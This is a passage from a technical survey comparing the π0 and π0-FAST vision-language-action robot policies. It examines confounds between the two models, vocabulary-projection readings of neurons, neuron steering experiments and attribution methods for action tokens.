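The −6 now belongs to the gripper, so the arm stays at 0.4 instead of moving from 0 to 0.8, and the gripper goes to −0.3 instead of 1. The program cannot distinguish the two cases using only the count.

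Another solution is to prevent invalid sequences while the model is writing. Dong and colleagues do this for their own tokenizer with a mask that allows only tokens that fit into the remaining space, and they saw no invalid sequences in 12,510 test episodes. A similar mask would be possible for FAST, because the length of every token is known and the vocabulary includes tokens for single coefficients that can fill any gap. In *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that all such repairs change the connection between the policy and the robot's actions. A mask would alter the probabilities from which the model draws its tokens, so a researcher studying the model's own probabilities would have to record them before applying the mask.

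## How controlled the comparison is

π0-FAST differs from π0 in more than its action tokens. It also trained for fewer GPU hours and receives the joint angles as text. If a researcher can read clear words from π0-FAST's neurons but not from π0's, any of these three differences could be the reason.

### What the models share

Both models start from PaliGemma, and their general-purpose versions were trained on the same mixture of robot data. About nine tenths of the mixture is Physical Intelligence's recordings (903 million time steps), and the rest comes from public datasets. Pertsch and colleagues updated the whole backbone during training, and π0's code also does this by default. Both models take images of 224 by 224 pixels.

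The latest common ancestor of π0 and π0-FAST seems to be PaliGemma. Physical Intelligence's repository has a separate base version of each model. Pertsch and colleagues describe π0-FAST as π0 combined with FAST, but their claim that it takes less compute to train would make little sense if it had inherited π0's training. Because of this shared origin, the two models' neurons correspond. Neuron 500 in layer 10, for example, had the same value vector in both before robot training, so an analyst can measure how far that vector has moved in each.

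Most of the evaluation tasks also come from the π0 paper, but the scoring sometimes differs. For laundry folding, Black and colleagues gave each item up to four points, for picking it up, flattening it, folding it and stacking it. Pertsch and colleagues measured the percentage of items that the robot folded and stacked. Scores are comparable within the FAST paper, which tests both models, but not always between the two papers.

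### What differs besides the output

| Difference | π0 | π0-FAST | Could confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that produce the motion | Action expert, 300 million | Backbone's language model, about 2 billion | Control and interpretability |
| Backbone's training signal | Velocity error, by way of the action expert | Next-token loss | Control and interpretability |
| Joint angles | Vector, enters the action expert | Text, enters the backbone | Control and interpretability |
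| Instruction | Capitals kept | Lower case, after the word "Task" | Mainly interpretability |
| Attention among motion positions | All slots | Earlier tokens only | Control and interpretability |
| Chunk length | 50 time steps | One second | Control and interpretability |
| Scaling of commands (DROID versions) | Mean and standard deviation | Percentiles | Mainly interpretability |
| Sampling | Random noise | Usually the most probable token | Control and interpretability |
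| GPU hours (general-purpose versions) | About five times as many | About a fifth | Control and interpretability |

π0 and π0-FAST use different parts of the network to produce motion. π0 uses its small action expert, while π0-FAST runs the backbone's whole language model for every token. This is true even though π0 is the larger model overall, with 3.3 billion parameters against 2.92 billion in *π0+FAST*, Hugging Face's PyTorch version of π0-FAST. If π0-FAST follows instructions better, the reason might be that a large pretrained network produces the motion, rather than that it outputs tokens. The difference also matters for interpretability. π0's action expert was never a language model, so failing to find words in it would be little evidence of what continuous outputs do to a pretrained network.

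**Training signal.** The velocity error is π0's only loss, and a copy of the model code on Hugging Face contains nothing that blocks its gradient from reaching the backbone. Early in training, then, PaliGemma's weights are updated by gradients that have passed through the action expert, whose weights start out random. π0-FAST's backbone instead continues training with the kind of loss that language models normally use. If words turn out to be harder to read from π0's backbone, these early gradients may be the cause. They aren't a necessary part of using continuous outputs, because the builders could block them.

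π0 sends the joint angles to its action expert, so its backbone can infer the arm's position only from the camera images. In π0-FAST, the backbone receives the angles as numbers in the input text, and even the image positions can attend to them. A probe that predicts from the backbone's hidden states whether the gripper is open could therefore succeed in π0-FAST by recovering one of these numbers, so a better result there wouldn't be an effect of action tokens. A fairer test would also probe π0's action expert. For control, rounding each angle to one of 256 intervals could lose some precision, while mixing the angles with the images early could help.

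The two models also receive the instruction in slightly different forms, according to Hugging Face's *tokenizer.py*, a copy of the code that prepares the text. π0 receives it as typed, apart from some cleanup of spaces and underscores and an added line break at the end. For π0-FAST, the code converts it to lower case and puts it between "Task:" and the joint angles. The word "Cup" can therefore become different tokens, at different positions, in the two models. Researchers who patch the hidden state of one word have to locate that word separately in each model, and writing all instructions in lower case would remove the difference in capitalization.

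Each action token in π0-FAST attends only to earlier tokens, so an analyst can follow a change in one token forward through the sequence, which π0's two-way attention doesn't allow. If influence is easier to trace in π0-FAST, part of the reason is this one-way order rather than the use of discrete tokens. The order might also affect control, because π0-FAST cannot revise a token it has already output, whereas π0 adjusts the whole chunk of actions at each denoising step.

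Black and colleagues use a chunk length of 50 time steps for π0 in all their tasks. That is one second on a 50 Hz robot but two and a half seconds on a 20 Hz arm, where a one-second π0-FAST chunk has only 20 steps. Pertsch and colleagues describe π0's chunks as typically one second long, so they may have shortened them for their own tests. The LIBERO configurations in another copy of the code on Hugging Face have a similar mismatch, with π0 predicting 50 steps and π0-FAST 10. With these settings, averaging an intervention's effect over the chunk would compare 50 steps of motion with 10. Setting π0's chunk length to 10 removes the problem, and the DROID configurations already do this.

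The number of predicted commands the robot executes before the next prediction also matters. In the DROID tests of Pertsch and colleagues, the robot executed either 8 or all 15 of the 15 predicted commands. A robot that executes fewer can react sooner to a mistake, whatever its output format.

**Scaling.** The DROID version of π0-FAST scales commands by percentiles, as the FAST paper recommends. The DROID version of π0 subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. A change of 0.1 in the network's output can therefore produce a different physical movement in each model. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the effects of interventions after converting the outputs to robot commands. The scaling might also affect control slightly, because it determines how much an error in each joint counts in π0's loss and how coarsely FAST rounds.

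Pertsch and colleagues chose random sampling for π0-FAST on the two-armed robots because of how it affected performance, so comparisons on those tasks include a small adjustment with no exact counterpart in π0. In interpretability experiments, the main complication is still π0's noise, which requires repeated runs.

Pertsch and colleagues compared the general-purpose π0-FAST with two versions of π0. The fully trained π0 performed about as well as π0-FAST but had used about five times as many GPU hours. The other π0 had used as much compute as π0-FAST and performed worse. Comparing models trained with equal compute is a fair way to tell which method learns faster. The fully trained π0 is the better comparison for studying how two competent models work inside, because its performance is close to that of π0-FAST.

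The fully trained π0, though, was trained for longer than π0-FAST, which confounds an interpretability comparison. Longer training on robots could erase more of what PaliGemma had learned, so clear words in π0-FAST's neurons might result from its shorter training. The compute-matched π0 would help to test this, but the repository offers only one base version of π0. Even with equal GPU hours, the two models may not have seen the same number of examples, since an update may take more compute in one than in the other.

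The π0 paper also has a "compute parity" version of π0, trained for 160,000 updates instead of 700,000. That is 23% of the full training, close to the one fifth that π0-FAST needed, but Black and colleagues chose the number to match OpenVLA, months before π0-FAST appeared. This version's results therefore can't replace the compute-matched comparison in the FAST paper.

### Which π0 and which π0-FAST

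The names π0 and π0-FAST each cover several sets of weights, and some of the differences above apply only to certain versions. The large gap in training compute is between the general-purpose models, but they also have the advantage of broad and nearly identical training data.

Pertsch and colleagues also trained both designs on each of four datasets: LIBERO, table clearing, shirt folding and DROID. These models are better for comparing control because they don't inherit the unequal training of the general-purpose versions. For LIBERO, the team combined four sets of tasks, totaling 270,000 samples, and trained one policy on all of them for 40,000 updates. The repository doesn't list these models, so outside researchers would have to train their own before studying the internals.

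Physical Intelligence offers a DROID version of each model, and these are easy to confuse with the DROID models in the paper. The paper's models learned from DROID without earlier training on the company's robot data, and they predicted 15 steps. The downloadable versions started from the general-purpose base models, so they carry over any effects of the base models' unequal training, and they predict 10 steps. According to the repository, the π0 version may follow instructions less well, which agrees with what Pertsch and colleagues found. But the paper's result comes from different weights, so anyone using the downloadable models to explain it would first need to reproduce it in them.

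It is also hard to check how similarly the company trained the two DROID versions. A later copy of the configurations on Hugging Face contains recipes for training π0-FAST and π0.5 on the full DROID dataset, but none for π0. The π0-FAST recipe only approximates the original. It trains the model to output joint positions in chunks of 16 steps, whereas the paper's DROID policy outputs joint velocities.

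### Evidence from π0.5 and OpenVLA

Most interpretability research on VLAs since 2025 has studied π0.5 or OpenVLA, so we can only infer how its findings apply to π0 and π0-FAST. OpenVLA outputs tokens, as π0-FAST does, but it has a different backbone and uses binning. It also normally predicts one command from one image. To test it on shirt folding, Pertsch and colleagues had to change its code to accept several images and predict one-second chunks. A method that explains one OpenVLA token may work less well on a FAST token, which can combine information about several joints and affects the whole chunk.

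π0.5 has features of both models. Its backbone learned partly from action tokens and usually receives the joint angles as text, as in π0-FAST, but an action expert produces the motion, as in π0. A result about π0.5's backbone may therefore apply better to π0-FAST, and a result about its action expert to π0. The details depend on the version here too. The configuration of π0.5 for LIBERO switches off the text input for joint angles, so a probe for the arm's position could give different results in the LIBERO and DROID versions.

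### An experiment that would isolate the output format

To isolate the effect of the output format, a team could start both models from PaliGemma and train them on the same examples in the same order. Both would receive the same text, including the joint angles, since π0.5 shows that a flow-matching model can take joint angles as text. The team would also match the scaling, the chunk length and the number of executed commands. Saving the weights at regular intervals would let the team compare the models after equal training and at equal performance.

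The action expert needs a different solution, because π0 has one and π0-FAST doesn't. The team could train four models:

| Output | Backbone produces the motion | Action expert produces the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | π0-FAST | New model |
| Continuous values | New model | π0 |

Comparing the two models in the right-hand column would change only what the action expert outputs, keeping its size and its connection to the backbone the same. Comparing the two in the left-hand column would change only the output in models without an action expert. If words were readable in both models on the left and in neither on the right, the likely cause would be the separate weights, not the tokens. Black and colleagues report that separate weights worked better than a shared set, so they apparently tried something like the continuous model on the left, but the repository doesn't include it.

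Every model would need several training runs with different random seeds. Two networks with the same design and data can still differ by chance, particularly in what single neurons do, so with only one network of each kind, nobody could distinguish a chance difference from an effect of the output format. The extra runs would take considerable but not prohibitive compute. Pertsch and colleagues trained one policy on DROID in about four days on eight H100 GPUs. At that rate, three runs of each of the four models would take about 9,200 GPU hours.

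Even these four models would not separate the effects of FAST's two changes, compressing the motion and turning it into symbols. To separate them, a fifth model could generate the cosine coefficients as continuous values by flow matching. If it performed like π0-FAST, the compression would explain π0-FAST's advantages in control, and the symbols would not be necessary for them. Pertsch and colleagues suggest combining compressed actions with diffusion in future work, though their interest is in control.

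For studying control, the existing pairs closest to this design are the models that Pertsch and colleagues trained side by side on single datasets. Interpretability research needs the weights, and the closest pair for that in the repository's list is the two DROID versions, which at least share a robot, a dataset and a chunk length. The code also includes baseline models for RoboArena, a benchmark for DROID policies, and these may be a closer match.

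## Reading internal vectors through the vocabulary

Vocabulary projection uses a model's own output matrix to turn an internal vector into a ranked list of words. Because it depends on tokens more directly than other interpretability tools do, it is the tool that tokenization is most likely to make usable. π0-FAST uses the output matrix to produce the tokens for every motion, and robot training adjusts that matrix, whereas π0 moves the robot without it.

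### How a neuron gets its list of words

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, derived the method from the way a transformer adds up its results. The score of a vocabulary entry v is uᵥ · h. The feed-forward step adds Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ to the hidden state h, so the score becomes

uᵥ · h + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) (uᵥ · wᵢ)

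Each neuron i adds fᵢ(x) · (uᵥ · wᵢ) to the score of vocabulary entry v. Since softmax exponentiates the scores, the neuron multiplies the probability of v by exp(fᵢ(x) · (uᵥ · wᵢ)), before softmax rescales all probabilities to add up to one. The product uᵥ · wᵢ doesn't depend on the input, so sorting the vocabulary by it gives the neuron a fixed ranking of all entries. The neuron's activity fᵢ(x) sets how strongly that ranking affects the scores for a given input.

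Suppose the product is 0.3 for "slow" and 0.1 for "cup". An activity of 10 adds 3 to the score of "slow" and 1 to that of "cup", which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e², or about 7.4, in favor of "slow". In PaliGemma the activity can also be negative, which lowers the scores of the words at the top of the neuron's list.

The derivation omits the last normalization, which rescales the hidden state before the output matrix, though Geva and colleagues checked that their findings hold with it included. It also covers only the direct path from a neuron to the output, so the ranking for a neuron in layer 3 leaves out its effects on what all the later layers compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, makes a related point about the logit lens: a hidden state from the middle of the network may not yet be in the format that the output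 matrix requires.

To test whether the rankings are meaningful, Geva and colleagues drew ten value vectors at random from each layer of two language models, GPT-2 and WikiLM. Graduate students in language processing read the top 30 tokens of each vector, spending 8.5 minutes per vector on average, and noted every pattern that at least four tokens shared, such as drinks or past-tense verbs. They could assign 37% of the tokens to a pattern in GPT-2, compared with 16% for artificial random vectors, and 55% compared with 23% in WikiLM. People evidently find patterns in meaningless lists too, but less often. The difference in GPT-2 was proportionally larger for patterns of meaning alone, at 25% compared with 4%.

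### Words and action tokens in π0-FAST

Häon and colleagues applied the same rule to ten value vectors from each of the 18 layers in both PaliGemma and the robot model trained from it. They called a pattern semantic if no simple rule of spelling or syntax explained it. Patterns were about as common after robot training as before. In the robot model, a vector in layer 15 favored "tough", "strength" and "strongest", and one in layer 18 favored Spanish first names such as Javier and Jorge, although the model never had to output any of these words during robot training.

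The researchers used PaliGemma as their baseline instead of random vectors, which Geva and colleagues had used. The comparison can therefore show that patterns persisted, but not how many a reader would have found by chance. The rule also counts action tokens as a pattern. One vector in layer 1 had only action tokens in its top ten, and the researchers classified it as patterned but non-semantic. Robot training could therefore replace words with action tokens without lowering the total number of patterns. The separate count of semantic patterns is better evidence that the words survived, though it is based on 180 of the model's 294,912 value vectors.

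Häon and colleagues also measured what share of the top 100 entries in each layer were action tokens. The share was at least a few percent in every layer and highest in the last. The 2,048 action tokens make up 0.8% of the vocabulary, so a few percent is several times the share expected in a random list. They infer that the model works on the robot's commands from its earliest layers on, instead of processing the task first and control afterward.

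They also state that robot training rewired less than 25% of the feed-forward neurons for action prediction. But their measurement counts entries in the neurons' token lists, not neurons. If a fifth of a layer's entries are action tokens, a fifth of its neurons could have lists made up entirely of action tokens, or every neuron could have some in its list. An action token in a neuron's list also doesn't prove that the neuron changed. Training changed both sets of vectors in the product uᵥ · wᵢ, so the row for an action token may have moved toward a value vector that stayed the same. Because the neurons of the two models correspond, multiplying PaliGemma's old value vectors by π0-FAST's new rows would show whether the neuron changed or only the row did.

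The team compared the base version of π0-FAST with the version adapted to DROID. They counted how often each token appeared among the top 100 entries of the value vectors in each version and tested whether the difference was significant. Nearly all of the largest changes were in action tokens. These appeared fairly evenly in the base version, but in the DROID version some appeared often and others rarely, as expected if one robot setup needs only part of the range of motions. The 200 most frequent tokens in DROID's instructions became 1.2 times as common on average. This need not mean that neurons adapted to those words, because the model reads instructions with the same matrix used to interpret the value vectors, and training on DROID also adjusts that matrix's rows for those words.

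Häon and colleagues state in their abstract, in both the paper and the publication record, that they studied π0 and OpenVLA, but their project page labels the robot videos π0-FAST. Working out which model each analysis used therefore takes some care.

| Analysis | Name used in the paper | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in value vectors | π0 | Almost certainly π0-FAST |
| Action tokens by layer | π0 and OpenVLA | Almost certainly π0-FAST, and OpenVLA |
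| Effect of DROID | π0-FAST | π0-FAST, base and DROID versions |
| Steering in simulation | OpenVLA | OpenVLA adapted to LIBERO-Long |
| Steering a real arm | π0 and π0-FAST | π0-FAST adapted to the team's own arm |

The first two rows follow from the results. π0 has no action tokens, and its training never reaches the feed-forward neurons in the backbone's last layer, where Häon and colleagues found the largest share of action tokens. None of their findings is therefore evidence about π0, whose outputs are continuous.

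### Steering by the words in the lists

A neuron's list might be a leftover from PaliGemma that has no role in moving the robot. To test this, Häon and colleagues set the activity of chosen neurons to a fixed value α. This adds

Σ (α − fᵢ(x)) wᵢ

to the residual stream, where the sum runs over the chosen neurons.

They began with OpenVLA in LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated tasks with several stages each. They hand-picked groups of 10 or 20 neurons whose lists suggested "fast" or "slow", set them to values between 2 and 20, and ran every task ten times per setting. The arm moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones, and up to 148.54% further in some settings. Distance moved does not show whether the robot completed its task.

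All ten comparisons between matched settings were significant at p < 0.001, but the effect sizes ranged from −0.091 to 1.419 standard deviations. The lowest is close to zero and has the wrong sign. An effect that small would normally need more than a thousand pairs of measurements to reach such significance, but each setting had only 100 runs. The test probably counted each time step as a separate measurement, even though time steps depend on one another, so the p-values are likely to overstate the evidence.

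In another experiment on OpenVLA, a clustering algorithm formed groups of neurons associated with "up". The average displacement was 0.098 for neurons from all layers, 0.086 for those from the later half and 0.007 for those from the earlier half. This fits the derivation, since there are fewer layers between a late neuron and the output.

Before testing on a real UR5 arm, the researchers had to adapt π0-FAST, which had never been trained on their setup. They recorded 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket at three heights, and 120 of putting a toy seal on a plate at three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. So if activating neurons associated with "low" made the arm travel low, the link between the word and the motion could not have come from labels in these demonstrations.

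For each concept, Häon and colleagues set six neurons to 10 and made ten runs. With the "low" neurons, the arm's highest point was lower than in any other condition. With the "slow" neurons, the model predicted the slowest movements. The "high" neurons, the "fast" neurons and six random neurons all gave about the same results as no intervention. Adding the concept words to the instruction had a weaker effect than setting the "low" and "slow" neurons. The team suggests that the model may already represent its normal motion as high and fast.

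The height result is stronger because the robot executed the steered commands and still carried the penguin to the basket. In the speed test, the computer calculated predictions for every condition at once, but the arm always executed the unsteered one. All conditions therefore received the same camera images, so the images can't explain differences between the predictions. But the test doesn't show that a steered robot would have finished the task slowly.

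A decoding failure could also look like slowness, because the released code replaces an invalid sequence with a chunk of identical commands. Häon and colleagues don't report how many such failures occurred. Li (2025) reports in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* that the FAST decoder often could not turn π0-FAST's output into actions after a different intervention on the model. Counting the failures in each condition would show whether they contributed to the "slow" result.

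If the neurons are numbered through the layers in order, as they are for OpenVLA, the groups also differ in depth. All of the "high" and "fast" neurons are in layers 15 to 17, while the "low" group includes one from layer 1 and the "slow" group includes two from layers 5 and 7. This difference could explain why only "low" and "slow" worked. But a random group would usually include early neurons too, and the random group had little effect. Repeating the experiment with several groups per concept, matched by layer, would show whether depth is the explanation.

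### From a token to a meaning

The name a researcher gives to a group of neurons may be wrong even when steering works. Häon and colleagues selected the "slow" group by searching for "slow" and "safe", but three of its six neurons favor words for safety, with no form of "slow" visible near the top. The "fast" group includes two neurons for "risk". One of the "low" neurons ranks "high" second, and one of the "high" neurons has "low" in its top ten. Opposites occur in similar contexts, so their rows in the vocabulary matrix may be similar. The researchers warn that a group can mix different behaviors, such as moving slowly to be careful and moving slowly because the robot is stuck, and that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

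Action tokens make the problem harder, because we can't infer speed from their numbers. The list for the "slow" neuron described earlier contains four action tokens, 1403, 1327, 1340 and 1450, and the list for one of the "fast" neurons includes 1446 and 390.

The translation is easier for OpenVLA. The second-ranked token for one of its "up" neurons is the action token for 0.428, a definite value on the command scale. But OpenVLA uses the same tokens for all seven values of a command, so 0.428 could raise the arm or turn the wrist, depending on where it appears in the command.

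A FAST token's meaning also changes with its position in the sequence, and more drastically. With chunks of ten time steps, as in the UR5 tests, a first token containing only the coefficient 3 raises the first joint's average position by 0.3/√10, or about 0.09 on the normalized scale. After 35 other coefficients, the same token adds a wave to that joint that repeats every four steps and leaves the average unchanged. One neuron could favor this token both when it shifts the average and when it adds the wave.

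Häon and colleagues report the token numbers but not what they decode to. The FAST vocabulary is public, so decoding the tokens would be an easy partial test of whether the "slow" neuron favors slow motion. A slow motion covers less distance within a chunk, so more of its coefficients round to zero. If the neuron does favor slow motion, its four action tokens should expand mainly into zeros and small numbers, and the "fast" neuron's action tokens should contain larger ones. A fuller test would insert each token where the model normally writes it, decode the whole chunk, and compare the speed with and without the token.

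Chan and Kao work in the opposite direction in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026). They choose a motion, convert it to tokens with FAST, and insert some of those tokens into the sequence as the model generates it. The model then completes the chunk. They know what the tokens mean because they started from the motion, so they don't need to interpret any neurons.

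Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that the logit lens does not transfer to VLAs, because actions are control values, not words in a language's vocabulary. They therefore name internal features by events in the robot's motion. Their argument is too broad for π0-FAST, whose output matrix scores both words and actions. But they are right about what matters most for a robot, because the ranking gives only token numbers for actions, and these must be decoded to connect them to a movement.

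A shared vocabulary also doesn't guarantee that the readable part of a hidden state controls the robot. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (Palnitkar and Kurdydyk, 2026) tested this in G0.5, a VLA from Galaxea. The model uses the same weights to write a short plan in words, a token that selects an arm, and then action tokens. The researchers mainly used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that estimates how a hidden state affects the model's later outputs. They used it to swap the components for "left" and "right" in the hidden states, then checked both the plan and the decoded motion.

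The exchange reversed the side named in 45 of 51 plans. It redirected none of 35 reaching movements to the other arm, whereas changing the word in the instruction redirected 10. So the hidden states did contain information that could change the arm, but not in the directions that correspond to the words. Adding a large vector at one layer changed which arms moved in 1 of 36 cases when the vector lay along the part of the instruction's effect that the lens can read, and in 35 when it lay along the remaining part. The exchange gave similar results with an ordinary logit lens.

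The exchange also stopped 11 of the 35 movements, while random changes stopped between 0 and 5. Stopping an arm is apparently much easier than redirecting it, which is another reason to treat the "slow" result with care. However, three quarters of G0.5's layers use a recurrent memory instead of ordinary attention, and its action tokens depended mainly on that memory. π0-FAST has no such layers, so its words and actions may be more closely connected. The shared vocabulary alone doesn't show that they are, but exchanging "left" and "right" in π0-FAST would test this directly.

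Palnitkar and Kurdydyk fitted a lens to the robot's own outputs, rather than to ordinary text, but this did not solve the problem. The lens returned the same quotation mark at 67 to 100% of positions, because one dimension of the hidden states had an extreme value everywhere.

### What remains readable in π0's backbone

A researcher can multiply the value vectors of π0's backbone by PaliGemma's vocabulary matrix, as in π0-FAST, but the resulting ranking of tokens would contain no meaningful action tokens. π0's training used the matrix only to process instructions as input. Li tested a more limited use of the matrix, applying it to the hidden states of the instruction.

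Li worked with a π0 adapted to LIBERO. For each task, he ran the model on 20 demonstrations and averaged the hidden states at each instruction token in each layer. He calls the result the task's text latent. To test whether it encoded the task, he replaced the instruction with blanks and added the text latent to the hidden states. He also turned the text latents of the first three layers into new instructions by choosing, for each position, the vocabulary entry whose embedding was closest in direction. The table gives the success rates in percent, each from 100 runs.

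| Instruction | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 95 | 97 |
| Blank | 28 | 16 | 23 |
| Blank, with text latent added | 94 | 82 | 81 |
| Words read from layer 1 | 92 | 66 | 98 |
| Words read from layer 2 | 73 | 19 | 85 |
| Words read from layer 3 | 56 | not reported | 68 |

Most of the new instructions look like nonsense. They consist of rare characters and programming terms such as "QSize", with an occasional ordinary word like "stove" or "cookie" where the original had one. π0 still often carried out the right task. Li points out that someone could use such text to give a robot instructions that bystanders cannot read.

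This is a better test than reading a list of words, since Li fed the words back into the model and observed the robot. But it tests the matrix at the input, where π0 did use it during training. In the first layers, a hidden state is still close to the embedding of its own token, so searching for a similar embedding mostly finds a substitute for the original word. The method gets worse within three layers, and the test doesn't show whether words are readable in the middle of the network.

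The three sets of tasks also differ in how well they test language. In LIBERO-Object, the target is always in the center or at the top right. Li showed that two instructions are enough for all ten tasks: "pick up the cream cheese" for any object in the center and "pick up the alphabet soup" for any object at the top right. With these instructions, π0 succeeded in 94% of runs and π0-FAST in 86%. A nonsense instruction therefore only needs to distinguish two places. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks start from the same scene, so the model needs the instruction to tell them apart. Success on these tasks fell to 19% with words read from layer 2, barely above the 16% for blanks.

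Li's experiments also affect how to interpret a readable word. When he moved the target objects to new places, both models failed in every run, because the arm went to where the object had been during training and picked up whatever was there. For these adapted models, "cream cheese" seems to stand for a location. An analyst who found "cream" and "cheese" at the top of a neuron's list would naturally conclude that the neuron represents the food, and would be wrong about the behavior it supports. This problem is the same for both output formats.

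Text latents can also steer π0 without any translation into words. To combine two tasks with text latents T₁ and T₂, Li added

(1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

to the hidden states of the instruction, with α rising from 0 to 1 during the run (a simplified form of his equation). This pushes the model toward the first task at the start and toward the second at the end. On 20 new combinations of familiar movements, success rose from 9% to 83%. Simply switching the written instruction halfway through achieved 69%, so much of the gain was available without access to the hidden states. The same switch brought π0-FAST from 15% to 35%. What π0 lacks is a way to put names to its internal vectors, while adding and subtracting them works well.

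### Reading the action expert through its last map

The action expert's hidden states have 1,024 numbers and the rows of the vocabulary matrix have 2,048, so the two cannot even be multiplied. The closest substitute for the output matrix is the linear map that turns the last hidden state into joint velocities. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, applied this map to every layer of π0.5's action expert and called the method an action lens. For a hidden state h from any layer, they calculated

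Â = X(τ) + 0.1 · R(h)

where X(τ) is the current noisy chunk and R stands for the model's last normalization and its final map. Â is what the chunk would be after the next denoising step if the action expert stopped at that layer. Since R belongs to the trained model, they didn't have to fit anything, but they caution that R(h) is not a calibrated prediction when h comes from an earlier layer.

They used the lens to test whether changing the instruction affects the predicted motion during denoising. They stored the inputs each time π0.5 predicted a new chunk in one successful run of a LIBERO-Object task. They then repeated each prediction with the same images, joint angles and noise but a different instruction, and measured the mean squared difference between the new Â and the original. A random sentence generally changed the predictions most. Naming another object in the scene changed them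 less, and naming something that wasn't there changed them least. The differences were usually larger at later denoising steps.

At least part of this growth occurs because Â accumulates the differences from every step so far. The two runs start from the same noise, but each denoising step adds a tenth of the difference between their velocities to the difference between their chunks. If the velocities differed by the same amount d at every step, Â would differ by 0.1d at the first step and by d at the tenth, so the squared difference would grow a hundredfold even if the model's sensitivity to the instruction stayed the same. Giving both runs the same X(τ) at every step would remove this effect. Replacing 0.1 with 1 − τ would also make the result easier to interpret, because the formula would then give the final command that each layer implies.

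A difference in motion also may not be in the right direction. In separate tests on LIBERO-Object, Jiang and colleagues gave the robot instructions that named another object in the scene. π0.5 went for the object from the original instruction in 86.5% of the runs and for the newly named one in only 13%. The action lens showed that the new word affected the predictions, but the researchers did not measure whether it moved them toward the new object. They could do so by comparing the change in Â, which is a motion, with the direction from the old object to the new one.

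The same reading should be possible in π0, whose action expert ends in a similar map and has a simpler normalization. A researcher could follow Geva and colleagues by multiplying the map by the value vectors of the action expert's 73,728 feed-forward neurons. Each neuron would then get a short list of joint velocities instead of words. One entry might be a push that closes the gripper, for example. Each entry always refers to the same joint, unlike a FAST token, and the slot at which the neuron is active gives the time step.

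However, the action map reveals much less of a vector than the vocabulary matrix does. It has 32 outputs, so at least 992 of the 1,024 dimensions of a hidden state have no effect on them. A neuron whose value vector lies in those dimensions would appear to do nothing, even if later layers turned its contribution into a large movement. The vocabulary matrix has far more rows than a hidden state has dimensions, so it need not miss any of them. A researcher could use the action map to find neurons that move a joint directly, but would need interventions to find those that influence the choice of object or the response to a word.

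## Attributing a single action token

Vocabulary projection shows what a vector favors whenever it is active, while attribution explains one particular motion. If a robot closes its gripper too early, an engineer may want to know whether the cup, a shadow on the table or a word in the instruction was responsible. An attribution method gives each part of the input, or each neuron or layer inside the network, a share of the result. Every such method divides up a single number F, but an action chunk contains many numbers.

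If xᵢ is the embedding of one word or image patch, four common methods calculate its share like this:

| Method | Share of part i | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ | One forward and one backward pass for all parts |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · average of ∂F/∂xᵢ between x′ and x | The same, repeated at every point between x′ and x |
| Occlusion | F(x) − F(x with part i replaced) | One forward pass per part |
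| Attention knockout | F(x) − F(x with attention to part i blocked) | One forward pass per part |

Here x′ is a neutral input, such as a blurred image. Blocking attention means adding −∞ to the relevant scores before the softmax, which sets their weights to zero.

The result of an occlusion test depends heavily on what replaces the hidden part of the image. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) hid the target object from π0.5 in four sets of LIBERO tasks. On average, painting over the object in the background color lowered success by 76 percentage points, blacking it out by 46 and pixelating it by 29. Painting over the gripper in the background color lowered success by 53 points, but blacking it out lowered success by only 7, probably because the black shape still shows where the gripper is.

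### The number to explain in π0-FAST

π0-FAST supplies a suitable number for every token it writes:

F = log p(Tₖ | T₁, …, Tₖ₋₁, o, ℓ)

The quantity to attribute is the log-probability of token k, given the images and joint angles o, the instruction ℓ and the earlier tokens. Its attribution shows which inputs made the token likely, given those earlier tokens. The training loss consists of the same terms with a minus sign, so existing code can calculate them for a whole chunk in one forward pass.

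Methods for language models therefore need little adaptation. *DEX-AR* (2026), for example, produces one image map per generated token in vision-language models. It uses gradients with respect to the attention weights and gives more influence to attention heads that focus on the image.

Gradients do run into trouble when the model is confident. The derivative of log p with respect to the token's own score is 1 − p, so at a probability of 0.99 only a hundredth of the gradient remains. A researcher can avoid this by comparing the chosen token a with an alternative b:

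log p(a) − log p(b) = (uₐ − u_b) · h

where uₐ and u_b are their rows in the output matrix and h is the last hidden state. The softmax's denominator cancels, and the gradient no longer shrinks as the model becomes more certain. The question is also more precise, since it now concerns why the model wrote a instead of b.

### The number to explain in π0

In π0 the analyst has to choose a number. One option is the velocity of joint j at time step t, in one denoising step:

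F = vₜⱼ(X(τ), o)

Here o includes the instruction. The attribution shows which inputs push that joint up or down in this correction, given the current noisy chunk X(τ). Another option is the final value of the joint:

F = εₜⱼ + 0.1 · Σ vₜⱼ(X(τ), o)

where the sum runs over the ten steps from τ = 0 to τ = 0.9. With the starting noise ε fixed, this shows what determined the command that the robot would receive. Every operation is smooth, so a program can trace the gradient back through all ten steps.

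Treating X(τ) as a constant in each step and adding up the ten separate gradients saves work but can give a badly wrong total. Suppose an ideal network is in a situation with only one right command A, so its velocity is (A − X)/(1 − τ). If some input raises A by a small amount δ, the final value also rises by δ, but the ten separate effects, which grow from δ/10 at the first step to δ at the last, add up to 2.9δ. The total is too large because each later step counts a correction that earlier steps have already partly made.

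The full gradient has a different weakness, which is that it can miss a word's effect on which side the robot takes around an obstacle. Suppose the word "left" raises the share of motions that pass on the left from 50% to 60%. For most noise samples, the robot passes on the same side with or without the word, so the final value hardly changes and the gradient gives the word almost no credit. Only samples near the boundary between the two outcomes change sides. A better method is to remove the word, repeat the run with many noise samples and count how often the side changes. In π0-FAST, the effect would appear directly as a rise of log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, in the log-probability of a token for the left side.

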